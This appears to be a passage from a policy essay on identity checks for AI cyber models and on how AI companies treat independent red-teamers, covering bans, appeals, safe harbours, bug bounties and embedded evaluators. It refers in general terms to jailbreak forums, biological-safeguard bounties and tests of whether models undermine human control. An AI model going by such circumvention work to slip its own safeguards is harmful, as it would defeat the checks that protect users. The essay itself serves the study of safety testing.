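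The rules give OpenAI a lot of discretion. Among other things, it considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the "broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That test probably favors a large security company over someone who maintains one small program in their spare time, even though that person may be no more likely to misuse the model. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so an honest applicant may never find out why they failed.

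The limits are clearest for freelancers, who can apply for Blue if they have a paid plan and a suitable hardware key but can't apply individually for Red. As a result, they currently get standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest general models. Someone who works alone through a registered company might apply as a business but would still have to persuade OpenAI that they had the necessary capabilities.

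Other people can't apply because of where they live. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and Yubico reported that OpenAI was tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions when it introduced the hardware keys. These limits probably keep out some hackers who work for hostile governments. They also exclude the hospital technicians and bank staff who defend computers in the same countries, many of whom use the same software as everyone else.

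O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, is most worried about open-source software, which large companies use but volunteers often maintain. Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can use GPT-6 Cyber to find flaws, but the maintainers of the code they depend on may have neither the model nor the staff to deal with the flaws found. O'Shei welcomes the head start for selected defenders, but expects the maintainers to be exposed when equally capable models become widely available.

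To reduce this gap, OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access and support over six months, with priority for defenders who lack resources (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* also announced a pilot that combines access with training for American local governments and water systems. These programmes may help organisations that can't afford the model, but subsidies don't help people whose country or passport makes them ineligible.

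Even members of verified access programmes can lose access without much explanation. In November 2026 a subscriber to ChatGPT's most expensive individual plan reported that OpenAI had closed their account without warning. The subscriber belonged to OpenAI's access programme for security specialists, according to VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026), which relied on a Chinese news site. Nobody has confirmed the reason. In an earlier case described by 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account 11 days later. It told the researcher that it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

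Eleven days is a long time for someone dealing with an attack in progress. A defender who fears a sudden ban may avoid sensitive work on OpenAI's models, or keep an open-weight model ready as a backup. OpenAI said in February that it expected many models with strong hacking abilities, including open-weight ones, to become widely available. Defenders who switch to an open-weight model can keep working, but the model may be weaker.

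## Independent researchers who test AI systems for flaws

Members of trusted-access schemes use AI to find flaws in other software. Other researchers look for flaws in the AI models themselves, often without asking the company that made them. In this work, which they call red-teaming, they try to make a system fail or cause harm so that they can report the flaw. To test whether a chatbot would help a poisoner, for example, a researcher has to ask it the questions a poisoner would ask.

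Reporting the flaw would distinguish the researcher from the poisoner, but the company may have to decide what to do about the account before it receives a report. In 2026 Anthropic blocked some biology researchers without knowing whether they wanted to develop a deadly pathogen, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. They weren't testing Claude, but they looked suspicious because they had hidden their location and what they were working on. A tester may have an innocent reason to hide the same things, because a company that recognises a tester could treat that account differently.

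### What a tester risks

If an AI company mistakes a tester for a criminal, a tester using a pseudonym loses an account, but one using a verified name may be banned permanently, especially where each person can have only one account. An academic banned this way could also lose access to the model for other work. Anthropic shares intelligence from misuse cases with the authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate, so the mistake could also affect how they treat the tester.

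A simple formula shows how these risks combine:

expected cost of a test = m × [(1 − r) × L + r × D]

Here m is the chance that the company mistakes the test for misuse, and r is the chance that it later reverses the ban. L is the tester's loss if the ban stands, and D is the cost of the delay if the ban is reversed. The numbers below, including $1,000 for D, are invented.

| Situation | m | r | L | Expected cost |
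|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway pseudonym | 5% | 0% | $100 | $5 |
| Verified name, no protection | 5% | 0% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Verified name, good appeals process | 5% | 90% | $20,000 | $145 |
| Verified name, company knows it is a test | 0.5% | 0% | $20,000 | $100 |
| Verified name, both protections | 0.5% | 90% | $20,000 | $14.50 |

Verification costs an honest tester very little with both protections, but without them it makes each test 200 times as costly as it was under a pseudonym. But a misuser with a throwaway account also risks only $5, and identity checks are meant to raise that amount. The company therefore needs protections that help testers but not misusers who claim to be testers.

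### Suspensions before the passport checks

The fullest account of how AI companies treated outside testers is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024). It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had done so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its model could reproduce copyrighted images. The suspensions cost hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it difficult to open new accounts. Even a pseudonymous tester could therefore lose more than the $100 in the table.

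Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most other suspensions to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge how many there were or whether the companies had good reasons for them. The paper's wider claims come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Some researchers delayed projects, chose less sensitive subjects, or shared their findings only with people they knew. The authors acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone who had already been scared off, which could make the problem look smaller than it was. On the other hand, they were campaigning for better protection, so people with complaints may have been more willing to talk to them.

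Some testing also moved to Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model that researchers liked partly because nobody could close their account for breaking the usage policy. Losing this useful work may leave the most widely used services with less scrutiny. The effect was probably limited, since OpenAI's models were also popular with testers and OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely.

OpenAI introduced its first document check a year after this paper, and Anthropic introduced its first two years after. The fear that Longpre and colleagues describe therefore came from vague rules and sudden bans, not from document checks. Verification could plausibly make that fear worse by making bans last longer, but we can't tell from their evidence by how much.

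One of the few figures on discouraged researchers comes from studies of social media. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue them. These reasons are self-reported, and the researchers feared a lawsuit rather than a ban, but their accounts suggest that fear of a company can stop research even when the researchers have done nothing wrong.

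More recent evidence shows that companies and platforms still shut people out, but gives little indication of how many of them are testers. Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Users filed 52,000 appeals in that period, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the number of appeals. Many of the banned accounts may have belonged to spammers, so a genuine researcher could have a much better chance of reinstatement. The security researcher whom OpenAI banned for reverse engineering got the account back.

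Amateurs have also lost places to share what they find. In December 2025 Reddit closed a forum with more than 229,000 members who discussed ways around chatbots' safety filters, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). X was changing its rules at the same time to make this punishable. Many members probably wanted uncensored chatbots and had no interest in reporting flaws, so the closure may have prevented some misuse as well as some useful testing.

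### The copyright exemption

In 2024, American researchers asked for an exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. Section 1201 forbids getting around the technical locks on copyrighted works, and the researchers worried that AI companies might use it against them.

The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption. She accepted that trustworthy AI was important but found that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms", not Section 1201 itself, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration disagreed and supported an exemption similar to the one for security research. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted Perlmutter's recommendations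 in full. The U.S. Copyright Office announced the result in *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

An official told reporters that the decision to deny the exemption was not a judgement on the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The exemption would have removed one possible ground for suing a tester, but a company could still have closed the tester's account. Perlmutter's reasoning therefore supports the view that testers mostly need better terms from the companies.

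### A promise not to sue or suspend

A safe harbour is a promise of protection for people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed two, one legal and one technical. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue a good-faith tester, and to make the tester's good faith known if someone else sues. Under the technical one, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise the tester's account, to offer a transparent appeal, and to restore accounts it suspended unfairly.

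In return, testers must respect other people's privacy, avoid harming users or systems, and report flaws promptly. Where a company's rules require it, they keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company should not be the only one to decide whether a tester acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves in 2024.

Criminals could claim to be researchers to get this protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what a person does, so someone who never reports a flaw, or who uses it to hurt people, can't claim it. This test suits lawsuits, because a court can review everything the person did. It is harder to apply to suspensions, because a company that waits to see whether a user files a report may give a criminal time to finish. Longpre and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that companies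 review projects in advance or handle appeals better.

A company's promise also doesn't bind the police. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but in some places asking a model for certain images can be a crime whatever the reason.

After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although it remained unclear what those terms covered. A journalist or a hobbyist, for example, might not count as academic. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre then made the argument to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), noting that Congress encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

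*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a central body to pass reports to every company affected. The central body would help because the same flaw often appears in several companies' models. A dated report could also help testers defend themselves, since it is good evidence of their intentions.

HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. It provides ready-made terms that companies can adopt, covering unintended behaviour as well as conventional security flaws. CyberScoop describes it as an attempt to give AI researchers protection like that in the Justice Department's policy. If a company and a researcher disagree about good faith, HackerOne advises them to consult common security practice, which is fairer than letting the company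 decide. But the terms protect testers only at companies that have adopted them.

### Bug bounties and pseudonyms

OpenAI runs a bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, and invites reports from hackers acting in good faith. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that such programmes, and the safe harbours attached to them, mostly covered traditional security problems such as breaking into someone's account. They usually didn't protect someone who showed that a model would produce hate speech or dangerous advice.

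Bounty platforms already let people work under lasting pseudonyms. A tester on HackerOne can use a username and build a reputation under it as companies accept their reports. To collect bounties, the tester has to give the platform tax and payment details. Testers can therefore hide their real names from the public and often from the company, but the platform can usually identify them.

Companies are stricter about more dangerous subjects. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get past all the biological safeguards in a new version of ChatGPT. Applicants had to give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted signed a non-disclosure agreement. These are reasonable precautions, because the winner would know how to get dangerous information out of the model, but the agreement also means that the public may never learn what the testers found.

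### Evaluators inside the companies

A few organisations now get far more access than any outsider with an account. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started to receive employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements.

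| Evaluator | Host | Size or length | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic may redact non-public information but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control | OpenAI may request redactions, and must confirm what its staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
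| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) gives the details of METR's team. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the other two teams. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms of Apollo's agreement.

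These schemes are the best example of how identification can help testers. No company would let an anonymous person examine unreleased models, training records or a model's private reasoning. Vetted evaluators can also run alarming tests without risking an automatic ban.

The company gains some control in exchange. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. That may be true, but the redactions mean readers have to take more of the argument on trust.

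Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although their leaders had publicly promised editorial freedom. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal in security research and can protect users, as long as it has a limit.

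In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but critics think the company has fallen well short. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

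Embedded evaluators also do a different job from most independent testers. They mainly examine training, internal use and the company's own safety tests. Somebody still needs to check how the public product responds to an ordinary customer, and an outsider with an ordinary account is well placed to do that.

### Who can't get in

Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join its researcher programmes. People without connections sometimes heard nothing after applying. A student with a good idea but no publications is likely to do badly under such a system, and checking identity documents won't help the student, because a passport doesn't show that its owner is a competent researcher.

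Journalists may want to publish before the company has approved anything, and may be investigating the company itself. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. A reporter on a similar story would have good reason not to register as a tester under their own name.

Critics may also doubt that a company will choose people likely to embarrass it. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to work in its offices, though OpenAI can screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the work, and can take disputes to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These safeguards help only the critics OpenAI invites.

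Testers in unsupported countries often have no honest way to test AI systems. One of the biology researchers whom Anthropic blocked had reached Claude from an unsupported region through servers in the United States. Someone who did the same to test the model would look just as suspicious, and showing a passport might only confirm that they weren't allowed to use it. Their absence matters for safety because outside researchers have found that models' safeguards can be weaker in less widely used languages.

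### Three ways to recognise a tester

| | Verified name with a safe harbour | Vouching third party | Stable pseudonym with a reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the tester's name | The AI company | A university or charity | Possibly nobody |
| Who answers for misuse | The tester | The third party, and through it the tester | The pseudonym, which loses its reputation |
| Who has most trouble joining | Critics and people from unsupported countries | People without an institution | Newcomers |

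Verified names suit people who already work openly. The company can exempt them from automatic bans, or phone them before it closes an account, whereas it has no one to phone if it knows only a pseudonym. But the company must commit to these protections, because a tester who hands over a passport while the company keeps complete discretion over bans gives up privacy and gains nothing.

Longpre and colleagues favour third parties as one way to widen access. An AI company would give a university API keys, and the university would decide which researchers could use them and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. The AI company could trace a suspicious request to the university but not to the individual researcher, whom the university could identify if there was a serious problem.

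Penalties would need to be set carefully. Suppose a university vouches for 40 testers, and each has a 1% chance a year of misusing the access or appearing to. The chance of at least one such case in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If the AI company cut off the whole university after one case, every tester there would face that risk of losing access each year. The university would probably reject unusual projects and unknown students, though the scheme was meant to help them. The paper also warns that companies might choose only a few partners or leave out critical ones, and suggests that a public research body help to select them.

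A stable pseudonym would be more useful to a journalist or critic who fears retaliation. Each confirmed report would improve the pseudonym's reputation, and a tester with a good record could face fewer restrictions. The personhood credentials described earlier could stop a banned tester from returning under a new pseudonym. Reputation takes time to build, so newcomers would start with the same restrictions as everyone else. A patient criminal could also report a few minor flaws to earn trust and then abuse it.

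The risk that a tester is dishonest may be acceptable when the test concerns political bias or bad medical advice, since a dishonest tester would gain little. It is much harder to accept for biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic and losing a reputation would be no punishment. For those tests, it seems better to rely on a university that knows the tester and supervises the work, even though some capable people won't find one willing to vouch for them.
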